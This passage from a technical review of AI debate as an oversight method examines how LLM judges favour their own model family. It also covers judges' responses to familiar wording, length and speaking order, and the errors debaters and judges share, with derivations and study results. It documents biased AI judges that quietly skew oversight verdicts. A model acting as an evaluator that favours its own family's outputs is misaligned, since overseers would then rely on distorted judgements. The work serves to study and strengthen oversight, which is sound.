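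The strength ratings come from the same judges suspected of bias, so the team also collected human verdicts. Three researchers compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The team dropped one researcher for poor agreement with the others, using criteria fixed in advance. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those 248 pairs, adding the human verdict raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. This is evidence against a large difference in quality, although two people who agree on two thirds of pairs could easily miss a small one.

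These checks don't rule out the explanation that judges differ in how well they tell good answers from bad ones. A judge that can barely tell them apart scores every candidate close to 0.5, which is too high for weak candidates. The Yi judge gave Yi's weak answers about 0.5. If it did so merely because it was noisy, the column method would still count the gap from 0.421 as favouritism. Similarly, a Qwen judge that distinguishes answers well would score Qwen's strong answers higher than a noisy panel does. Leaving out the Qwen judge cuts the overall lift to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other judge doesn't reduce it.

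Noise can't explain the Gemma result, however. The Gemma judge scored Gemma's answers above 0.5 while the other judges scored them below, and noise alone never moves a score across that midpoint. The direction of the effect is therefore probably real, but the effect sizes for Qwen and Yi are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

The replication is also a bit weaker than it looks, because it used smaller judges. The team repeated part of the judging at higher numerical precision and measured a lift of 6.6 points, almost exactly the original figure, but smaller judges in the original set-up had shown a lift of 4.6 points. Across 72 reasonable ways of running the analysis, the lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

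It's also unclear how far the result reflects judges favouring their family rather than their own text. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own text, but the large judges behind the main figure and the small judges in the replication scored the same answers. Unless a third set of models wrote those answers, some judges in one of the two runs were scoring their own text.

The experiment covers only open-ended prompts in English and models with public weights. It doesn't include questions with a known right answer, which most debate experiments use.

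### Three other measurements

Most other work measures self-preference, a judge's favouritism towards its own text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, also keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions asked by practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which.

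answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges did this, by margins ranging from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same data show why a simple win rate is misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, the highest rate of any judge. But the other judges also placed its answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias was only 0.97 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of competitors, an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Difficulty telling good answers from bad can't explain that gap, because a judge ranking at random would have placed its own answers at 4.5 on average.

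For debate experiments, the more useful number is how a judge treats a different model from its own family. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than outsiders did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the family effect. Some algebra on the two published averages does, provided that both are simple averages over the same rankings. Let O be the lift a judge gives its own answer and S the lift it gives its sibling's, both relative to the six judges from other families. Then

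(O + S)/2 = 1.27 and O − S/7 = 1.22

The second equation includes S/7 because the sibling is one of the seven "other" judges. The solution is O ≈ 1.39 and S ≈ 1.16. A judge apparently favours its sibling's answers almost as much as its own, so choosing a different model from the same family would do little to reduce the bias.

The judges also showed favouritism, about half as strongly, when they ranked conversations of two to eight turns between a model doctor and a simulated patient. The study's blinded review by physicians is unfinished, so its results have not yet been checked against expert judgement.

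Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical. Suppose that a judge has answered a question wrongly and must now choose between its own answer and a correct one. It may pick its own out of favouritism, or because it still can't solve the question. To tell these apart, the team replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again:

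excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

An evaluator quality baseline compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it would have voted for another model's wrong answers. On the MMLU exam, for example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and would have voted for another model's 42.7% of the time, an excess of 19.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

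One of the datasets was QuALITY, the source of the questions in DebateQD and several other debate experiments. There Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest judge in DebateQD, had an excess of −6.5 points, meaning that it was less inclined to vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's. That is mildly reassuring about the 7B results. On MMLU, though, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen model, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B, so the larger DebateQD judges are more of a worry. (The 72B figure rests on only 50 questions.)

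The third study removes writing style altogether by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence ingredients and had each model choose 20 of them, 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

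Before any adjustment, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while a Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. After adjustment for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.181 points. It fell to 0.003 when the team left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same two scores.

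The effect of those two judges seems to reflect the discernment problem again. Neither had much of a raw preference for its own work, but a judge that scores everything alike gives its own weak selections the same scores as better ones, which looks like favouritism after adjusting for quality. A second analysis that kept all ten judges but let the level of self-preference vary between them also found no significant average effect. The differences between judges were large, however, so an average near zero doesn't mean that any particular judge is neutral.

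### Why the results disagree

| Study | What stays fixed | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | the candidate family | the judge | 3.4 to 8.4 points in every family |
| Ansari and colleagues | the exact answer | the judge | 1.22 positions out of eight |
| Roytburg and colleagues | the judge, the question and the answer being wrong | who wrote the wrong answer | about a tenth of the raw effect remains |
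| Chae and colleagues | selection quality and judge strictness, by statistical adjustment | whether the judge made the selection | no significant average effect |

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Roytburg and colleagues found that most earlier estimates of self-preference were too high, but the preference that remained under their baseline was still significant in about half of their experiments. That baseline may also remove some of the preference for the judge's own family, because the matching rule allows the other wrong answer to come from the same family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen text, comparing its own wrong answer with another Qwen model's hides that preference.

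The rest of the difference probably comes from the material. Chae and colleagues' judges had no prose to read, so if favouritism depends on familiar phrasing and formatting, they had no basis for it. Ansari and colleagues' judges read long medical answers that contained plenty of both. The lack of a checked right answer also matters. When a GPT model ranks a GPT answer first, the two may share a sensible view of what a doctor needs to know or a mistake, and comparing judges with one another can't show which.

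Smaller checks within other projects mostly find some favouritism, but its size varies widely. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges gave their largest advantage to their own family, though the effect was by far the smallest for GPT-5. Five of the six judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) preferred their own answers. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges rated their own family between 0.17 and 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. This was small compared with the general leniency of one Gemma judge, which added about 1.2 points to every model's score, and leaving out the same-family judge didn't change the models' ranking.

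*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is the clearest counterexample. It subtracts the human score for each answer, then the average effect among judges from outside the family, and finds no significant favouritism in any of three families. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, uses the same double subtraction. Where human verdicts exist, double subtraction is the best of these designs, because the first step removes differences in real quality and the second removes any preference that all models share but people don't.

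Researchers designing a debate experiment can reasonably assume by default that a judge will modestly favour its own model family, though particular judges may favour it strongly. None of these studies justifies applying one judge's correction factor to another.

### Hiding and revealing names

Hiding the models' names is the easiest precaution, and debate transcripts usually do it already by calling the speakers A and B. It doesn't remove the preference, since the judges in all the main results above saw no names. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer to 200 of their questions with the name of the model that wrote it, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

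Chae and colleagues found a much stronger effect from labels. They paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered them below it.

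These results are compatible because the labels gave the judges different information. The label "your own" identifies the work as the judge's. The label "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows that it is itself GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also invokes the model's reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with three commercial judges in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Model size may also matter. *UDA* (2025) cites earlier work that found real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones.

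The effect of a label can also depend on the scoring criterion, so an experimenter can't assume that a visible name shifts every score by the same amount. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

Most tests of anonymised debaters use cooperative debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of one model answer a question, read a peer's answer and revise their own. The standard prompt labels one answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's, while the anonymous prompt lists both as opinions in random order. They measured how often a model that disagreed with its peer switched to the peer's answer, minus how often it kept its own. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical exam questions, this difference was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without.

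So the labels had made the models defer to their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The label "your own" had the opposite effect on Chae and colleagues' judges, which suggests that a label's effect depends on whether a model is revising an answer or scoring one. Anonymity also made models less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

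This experiment can't show whether anonymity works against a judge that recognises style, because the debaters were copies of one model (in one variant, with different personas) and nobody judged them. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes closer by testing three advocates with their names visible or hidden. In three of its four teams, one model plays all three advocates, and the fourth team mixes GPT, Gemini and Claude. The paper also compares hiding the names in one place with hiding them everywhere, because a fact-checking model earlier in the process passes its own name along. Debate experiments can leak identity in similar ways, such as when a debater mentions its developer mid-argument.

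A direct test for debate would use saved transcripts of debates between models from two families. The same judge would read each transcript with the names hidden, with the true names and with the names swapped. The difference between the judge's verdicts under true and swapped names gives the effect of the label, and any favouritism that remains when the names are hidden must come from the text.

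### What a family bonus does to a debate

None of these experiments measures family preference in a debate where two sides argue for opposing answers. What follows is a derivation from a simple model, not a measurement. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and 1 to 73%. Suppose that

log-odds that J picks D₁ = x + λ(m₁ − m₂)

Here x is how much stronger D₁'s case looks to this judge, λ is the family bonus, and m₁ and m₂ are each 1 if the corresponding debater is from the judge's family and 0 otherwise. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave their own family 55.1% of the points on average, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.2.

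In self-play, m₁ = m₂ and the bonus cancels, whether or not the judge belongs to the debaters' family.

If only D₁ shares the judge's family, the bonus remains. D₁ would then win 55% of its debates against an equally good opponent, a lead of about 35 Elo points. Swapping sides doesn't remove the bonus, because D₁ gets it on either side.

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, ran the same debate tournament on 50 exam questions under seven judges, which gives a rough check with real debates. In each tournament, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 300 debates against three Mistral models. It won 191 and 192 under the two OpenAI judges (63.8%) and 176 and 190 under two Mistral judges (61.0%), a difference of about one standard error. (A third Mistral judge couldn't follow the verdict format.) With λ = 0.2 the gap should have been around nine points, since the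 OpenAI judges would add the bonus and the Mistral judges would subtract it. The bonus therefore looks smaller here, although 50 questions are too few to settle it. GPT-4o mini won only about 55% under two Llama judges, which belong to neither family, so differences in the judges' ability mattered more than family.

In consultancy there is no second debater to cancel the bonus. Let t be the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and c its general readiness to believe a consultant. The log-odds of accepting a consultant from the judge's family are c + t + λ when the answer is right and c − t + λ when it is wrong. If half the consultants defend wrong answers, then

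accuracy = ½[σ(t + c + λ) + σ(t − c − λ)]

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The table gives the result for t = 1. A self-play debate in which the right side has the same advantage of 1 gives 73.1% accuracy in every case. The last column uses λ = 2 because GPT-5.6 Sol, converted to log-odds in the same rough way, favoured its own medical answers by about 2.2.

| Judge's attitude to consultants | No bonus | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 |
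|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical (c = −1) | 69.0% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 73.1% | 72.9% | 61.1% |
| Trusting (c = 1) | 69.0% | 67.5% | 55.1% |

A family bonus can therefore make debate look better than it is by lowering the accuracy of the consultancy it is compared with. With a neutral judge and a bonus of ordinary size, the distortion is 0.2 points, because the bonus helps consultants who are right nearly as much as those who are wrong. The distortion reaches 1.5 points with a trusting judge and many times that with a judge as biased as GPT-5.6 Sol. With a sceptical judge, a small bonus offsets some of the excess doubt and makes debate's advantage look smaller.

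Open consultancy can also reverse the effect. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, believing it more usually helps the judge. With a neutral judge, a bonus of 0.2 raises accuracy from 73.1% to 75.3%, which again puts debate at a disadvantage in the comparison.

The cancellation also requires the debaters to disagree. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, the critic may endorse the proposer's solution. When it does, two members of the same family recommend the same verdict, and their bonuses add up instead of cancelling. The debaters and judges always shared a developer, so this could have affected the debates as well as the consultancies. Elasky and colleagues do list a judge's preference for its own text among the biases relevant to debate transcripts.

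Even when two copies of a model argue opposite sides, a judge's bonus for its own family cancels out only if both copies get the same amount. A model defending a false answer may write less naturally than one defending a true answer. If the judge favours its family's usual style, the honest side would get a larger bonus, and self-play accuracy would be too high.

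## Familiar wording, length and speaking order

If a judge favours text from its own model family without seeing any names, something in the text must be influencing the verdict, and familiar wording is the obvious candidate. An argument's length and its place in the transcript can also influence any judge, including a human, without bearing on who is right.

### Measuring familiar wording

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a judge's own probabilities can show how familiar it finds a text. The experimenter feeds the judge a finished argument and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For an argument y with T tokens, the mean log-probability per token is

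ℓ_J(y) = (1/T) × [sum over t of log p_J(y_t | all the text before y_t)]

The closer ℓ is to zero, the more predictable the wording is to judge J. Dividing by T stops long arguments from looking unfamiliar just because they are long. Some papers instead use perplexity, e^(−ℓ), which is lower for more familiar text.

In the crossed experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, or probabilities of about 50% and 25%. The team then added a likelihood advantage to their regression, defined as the answer's mean log-probability minus its opponent's. The same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, the 61% drop mentioned earlier, but remained significant. Similarity between texts, measured with a sentence-embedding model, was not a significant predictor (p = 0.91).

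A coefficient shrinks whenever a new variable overlaps with the old one, so the 61% figure doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Text from a judge's own family is more predictable to it on average, which makes the likelihood advantage partly a proxy for family. Shared training might also shape both a family's phrasing and its preferences, in which case predictability would accompany the preference without causing it. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change scale when any new predictor is added. Finally, the team measured only the first 400 characters of each answer.

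The embedding result is weak evidence in the other direction, because embeddings mostly capture meaning and broad style and can miss headings, lists and hedging. A judge could respond strongly to those features even when the embedding measure misses them.

Other studies also suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges reward low-perplexity text more than people do, whether or not the judge wrote it. But in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated only weakly with the judge's preference (about −0.3 to −0.4), and the judge favoured English over Chinese even at equal perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference in the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge, with a ratio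 of 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, where 1 means no self-preference.

Researchers can compute ℓ for each debater's arguments and report the gap next to the win rate. They should leave verified quotations out of the calculation, because quotations are evidence rather than style and will be predictable to a judge that was trained on the story. Adjusting the win rate for the gap is riskier, because if true arguments tend to be easier to predict, the adjustment removes some of the advantage they should have. Computing ℓ requires the judge's probabilities for text it reads, which open models provide but many commercial services don't.

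### Length

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. When Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their arguments after criticism, the revised arguments won more often but were also longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They then ran a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, and Elo ratings rose noticeably with length under a GPT-4-Turbo judge.

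People may have the same bias. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used a rhetorical trick. Making a side more verbose raised its share of verdicts by an estimated 11.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The estimate for all four tricks together was 8.6 points, which was statistically significant. The verbose side also got an extra supporting reason, so the verbosity estimate doesn't isolate the effect of length. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so a long argument that wasn't selected this way would probably have a smaller effect.

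The usual control is a word cap, which has to be enforced outside the prompt because models differ in how closely they follow a requested length. Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. If the prompt were the only control, any comparison of these two debaters would also reflect the difference in length. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words, generated spare arguments and rejected any outside the range of 70 to 150. When too few remained, they truncated the long ones. This can still disadvantage the model that overshoots most, because its arguments will be truncated most often.

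The alternative is to let lengths vary and adjust for them afterwards. In the log-odds model from the previous section, this adds one term:

log-odds that J picks D₁ = x + λ(m₁ − m₂) + κ log(L₁/L₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two sides' arguments, and κ is how strongly the judge responds to length. If κ were 0.3, a debater who wrote twice as much as an equally good opponent would win about 55% of the time, the same win rate that an ordinary family bonus would give. Setting L₁ = L₂ gives the adjusted result. Awuni and colleagues' regression included a similar length ratio.

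Adjusting for length with a regression works only if the models' response lengths overlap. If one model always writes more than the other, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. It also treats every extra word as padding, although some of those words may contain the decisive quotation.

A cap has a similar drawback. A false claim can be short, but refuting it often takes several steps, so an equal cap can favor the debater making the false claim. In the debate about Teena, Debater B needed only one quotation, while Debater A had to explain when Eddie said it and support that explanation with a second quotation.

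It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In Khan and colleagues' main test, the correct side's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of human judges' errors, and in 26% the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. More space might have helped, but some debaters wasted space by repeating old quotations. The team also tried arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words on human judges. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all their GPT-4 debate trials without judge questions, so length can't have made a large difference there. Longer debates can even make a weak judge less accurate. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's did not.

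These were reading questions, which one good quotation is often enough to answer. Explaining an error in a proof or a program may take many more words. A sensible test would run each protocol under a tight length cap and a loose one, without counting verified quotations towards either. If debate's advantage over consultancy appears only under the loose cap, the tight cap was probably suppressing useful rebuttals. The cap matters even more once reinforcement learning rewards debaters for winning.

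### The reversal test for order

To test for order effects, the experimenter shows the judge the same two texts twice, swapping their positions the second time. A reversal occurs when the judge names a different winner. Some reversals are noise, but Awuni and colleagues point out that noise alone can produce only a limited number.

Suppose that the judge prefers one text and picks it with probability p on each reading, independently and regardless of position. A reversal requires picking the preferred text once and the other text once, which can happen in two ways:

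R_noise = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 50% when p = 0.5. If p varies from pair to pair, the overall rate is an average of numbers that never exceed 50%, so it can't exceed 50% either.

Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q. Picking the same slot twice means picking different texts, because they have changed places:

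R_slot = q² + (1 − q)²

This is never below 50%, and it reaches 100% for a judge that always picks the same slot. Solving for q gives

q = ½[1 ± √(2R − 1)]

The Gemma judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, far above the noise ceiling. Under the slot model, q is 0.88 or 0.12, and 0.88 is the right solution because the judges overall leaned heavily towards the first slot. The Yi judge reversed on 53.4%, which would make q about 0.63, but that rate is only about two standard errors above the ceiling. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below the ceiling, so their reversal rates alone don't show whether the cause is noise or a milder order effect.

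Their choice of slot can. Under the noise model, picking the first slot twice and picking the second slot twice are equally likely, each with probability p(1 − p). The panel as a whole picked the first answer 77.8% of the time and gave consistent verdicts on 44.6% of pairs. A consistent pair contributes one first-slot pick out of two, so the share of pairs on which a judge picked the first slot twice must be about

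0.778 − 0.446/2 = 0.555

That accounts for essentially all the reversals (55.4%), but it would account for only half of them if they were noise. So order probably caused most of the Llama and Qwen reversals too. It also suggests that in Gemma's result the judge may have chosen by position on about 79% of pairs and by content on the rest, rather than leaning towards the first slot with a probability of 0.88 on every pair.

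The preferred slot depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where judges compared summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot twice on 794 pairs and the first slot twice on one. For GPT-4o-mini, the counts were 273 and 27. Applying a correction based on one judge's preferred slot to another judge could therefore double the bias.

Asking the same question again without swapping the order directly measures noise. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with judges of edited images. One Qwen judge reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, but on only 10.5% when it saw the same order again. A judge's confidence can't replace this test, since Khan and colleagues found cases where GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict and was over 98% confident both times.

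The 50% ceiling applies only when the judge must pick a winner. If ties are allowed, noise can push disagreement between the two readings above 50%, so tied verdicts need to be counted separately. Even without ties, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found disagreement rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, so one judge's rate is a poor predictor of another's.

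### What averaging both orders removes

The standard remedy is to average the verdicts from both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first slot gives neither side an advantage. But averaging also discards any real preference that is weaker than the judge's position bias.

Suppose a judge prefers D₁'s case by 0.5 in log-odds and adds 1 to whichever side comes first. With D₁ first, the total is 1.5 in D₁'s favour. With D₁ second, it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and D₂ wins. The averaged verdict is a tie, even though the judge prefers D₁. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, which recovers the preference. Researchers should therefore save the judge's probabilities where they can.

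In Awuni and colleagues' data, the same-family lift rises from 6.7 to 21.1 points when only consistent pairs are counted, which suggests that averaging hides a good deal of preference. The higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and more of them come from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

The same loss affects judge accuracy. If position decides a share r of debates and the judge is right on a share a of the others, then with balanced positions

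accuracy = (1 − r)a + r/2

When r = 0.6, a judge with a = 80% scores 62% and one with a = 70% scores 58%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 4. Random placement, which Kenton and colleagues considered sufficient, doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Their judges often showed more position bias in debate than in other protocols, so this bias could lower accuracy more in debate than in consultancy.

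### Simultaneous and sequential turns

In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying and gets the last word.

Swapping the order of the arguments in a finished transcript works only for simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, the second argument answers the first, so the swapped transcript would no longer make sense. The experimenter has to run a new debate with the speaking order reversed, and the new debate will differ in content as well as order.

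*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of six pairings. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest and weakest debaters, where skill may have outweighed order. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the formats.

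These results are compatible. If the true side speaks second half the time, a bonus for speaking second helps it in half the debates and hurts it in the rest, so win rates can shift a lot while average accuracy barely moves. Carro and colleagues' questions also had no agreed right answer, which probably made it easier for speaking order to affect the outcome.

Their sequential result could come from the advantage of an unanswered rebuttal or from a judge that favours whatever comes second. Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, favours the second option when comparing summaries, even though that task involves no rebuttals. Measuring the same judge's slot preference on simultaneous debates and subtracting it from the sequential result would give a rough estimate of the advantage of an unanswered rebuttal.

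Human judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, more often sided with the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the same gap could appear if the two stories in which the true side spoke first were easier to judge.

Simultaneous turns are the better default when two debaters defend assigned answers, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses them to avoid favouring the second speaker. But every reply comes a round late, and both closing arguments go unanswered. When a critic assesses a proposer's solution, the turns can't be fully simultaneous because the critic has to read the solution first. The experimenter can instead rotate the models through both roles and report the results for each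 role separately.

### Rewriting every argument into one style

A more ambitious control is to have a separate model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style before the judge reads them. This changes wording and formatting directly and can also even out length. The evidence on this control is mixed, and it comes from judges comparing ordinary answers rather than debate arguments.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite pairs of answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. It measured self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave those answers. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B in the attractive style, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the humorous style.

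Part of that drop could have come from DeepSeek-V3 improving the answers it rewrote. Both judges were small models competing against much larger relatives. If rewriting improved the small models' weaker answers, the panel would rate them higher, and the gap between judge and panel would shrink even if the judge was as biased as before. The team checked that meaning survived by plotting embeddings of the answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets overlapped, but such a plot would hardly change if a rewrite dropped a "not" or altered a date.

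Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made a much smaller change on QuALITY questions. When the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, they replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then picked the right answer more often, with Mistral-Small-24B, for example, rising from 26.8% to 33.5%. The same edits had much less effect on models judging other models' answers, and human raters found no difference in quality, so the edits seem to have worked by making the judge's own text harder to recognise.

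Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges favoured their own wrong answers more than before, although this step should have removed the rest of the bias if familiar wording were the only cause. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the style is equal, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. That seems plausible, but a judge may also do a poor job of paraphrasing an answer it disagrees with. The paraphrases would need the same quality checks as the synonyms to rule this out.

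So a rewriter can distort a debate in at least three ways:

- **It adds its own family's style.** If the rewriter and judge are related, the resulting bonus cancels between two debaters but not for a lone consultant.
- **It repairs weak arguments.** A capable rewriter may fill a gap in the reasoning or quietly drop a contradiction that the judge should have noticed.
- **It loses evidence.** A smoother paragraph may no longer say where in the story a quotation came from.

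### Checking the rewriter

With only one rewriter, the researchers couldn't tell which of these had happened, so the experiment needs several. They would save the finished debates and have them restyled by three models from families that supply neither a debater nor the judge. They would give each rewriter one argument at a time, so that it can't copy points from the other side, and wouldn't tell it which answer is correct. Software would keep the verified quotations unchanged and enforce a common length. The same judge would then read the original debates and all three restyled versions, each in both speaking orders.

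If a debater's lead shrinks by about the same amount under every rewriter, the debater's style probably contributed to it. If the lead shrinks under one rewriter but grows under another, the rewriters themselves are affecting the result, and no single version should be reported as the main finding.

That comparison means little unless the arguments kept their meaning. Software can check names, numbers and quotations. To check the reasoning, a reader who doesn't know which version is the original can list every claim that appears in only one of them. Mahbub and Feng could use a stricter test when they restyled computer programs, because they could run the code. They discarded the rewritten programs that gave different output, about 2% of the total.

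Debates have no such test, but researchers could approximate one by planting known mistakes in a sample of arguments, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong scene. They would then count how many mistakes remain after the rewriting, because a rewriter that corrects them is changing the substance of the arguments as well as the wording.

Self-play debates provide a final check on the rewriting. Two copies of one model already share most of their style, so rewriting their debates should barely change judge accuracy. A clear fall in accuracy would suggest that the rewriter dropped evidence. A clear rise is harder to interpret, because the rewriter may have strengthened the true side or removed fluent phrasing that was helping the false one. The planted errors help distinguish these two explanations.

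## Errors that debaters and judges share

Restyling the arguments can weaken a judge's preference for familiar wording, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge and the debaters all make. Suppose a proposer writes a program that crashes on an empty list. Debate catches the bug if the critic notices it and convinces the judge, or if the judge notices it independently. If all three overlook the empty list, the critic endorses the program despite its incentive to point out bugs, the judge agrees, and the transcript looks just like one from a debate about a correct program.

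Assigning sides helps a little, because one debater has to argue for the right answer even if it would have chosen another. But a debater that has misread the story will probably pick weak quotations, and a judge inclined to the same misreading will find the other side's case more natural. Asking the judge again doesn't correct a shared misreading. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that a protocol can overcome random noise in a human judge's answers by sampling enough of them, but it also has to be robust to the judge's systematic errors.

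An error that the debaters and judge share always favours the wrong side, so self-play doesn't cancel it. A shared taste in writing can favour either side, and self-play cancels it because both sides benefit about equally. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can have a person rewrite the wrong answer in their own words. If the judge still accepts it, familiar wording is unlikely to be the reason.

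### What a shared miss costs

Suppose that a critic and a judge, each working alone, miss 30% of the flaws in a set of solutions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The general formula appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, and both miss 19.5%. For 1,000 flawed solutions, that gives:

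| | Independent misses | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the flaw | 490 | 595 |
| Only the critic catches it | 210 | 105 |
| Only the judge catches it | 210 | 105 |
| Both miss it | 90 | 195 |

The judge alone catches 700 flaws whether or not its errors correlate with the critic's. Unless the argument leads one of them to notice a new flaw, the critic can add only the flaws that it catches and the judge misses. The correlation therefore halves the maximum gain from debate, from 21 percentage points to 10.5. A study could find a small benefit from debate even with a skilled critic and a sound protocol.

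Using better models reduces joint misses, and so does using more diverse ones. If both miss rates fall to 20% and ρ stays at 0.5, joint misses fall from 19.5% to 12%. Reaching 12% with the original miss rates would require ρ to fall to about 0.14.

With three roles, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three fail on the same question. If the proposer, critic and judge each fail on 30% of questions when working alone, and the failures of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, all three could fail together on anywhere from 9% to 19.5% of questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this problem arises with three or more models and shows that it matters in practice. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.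 An experimenter who wants to know how often every role fails therefore has to count those questions directly.

### Giving the same wrong answer

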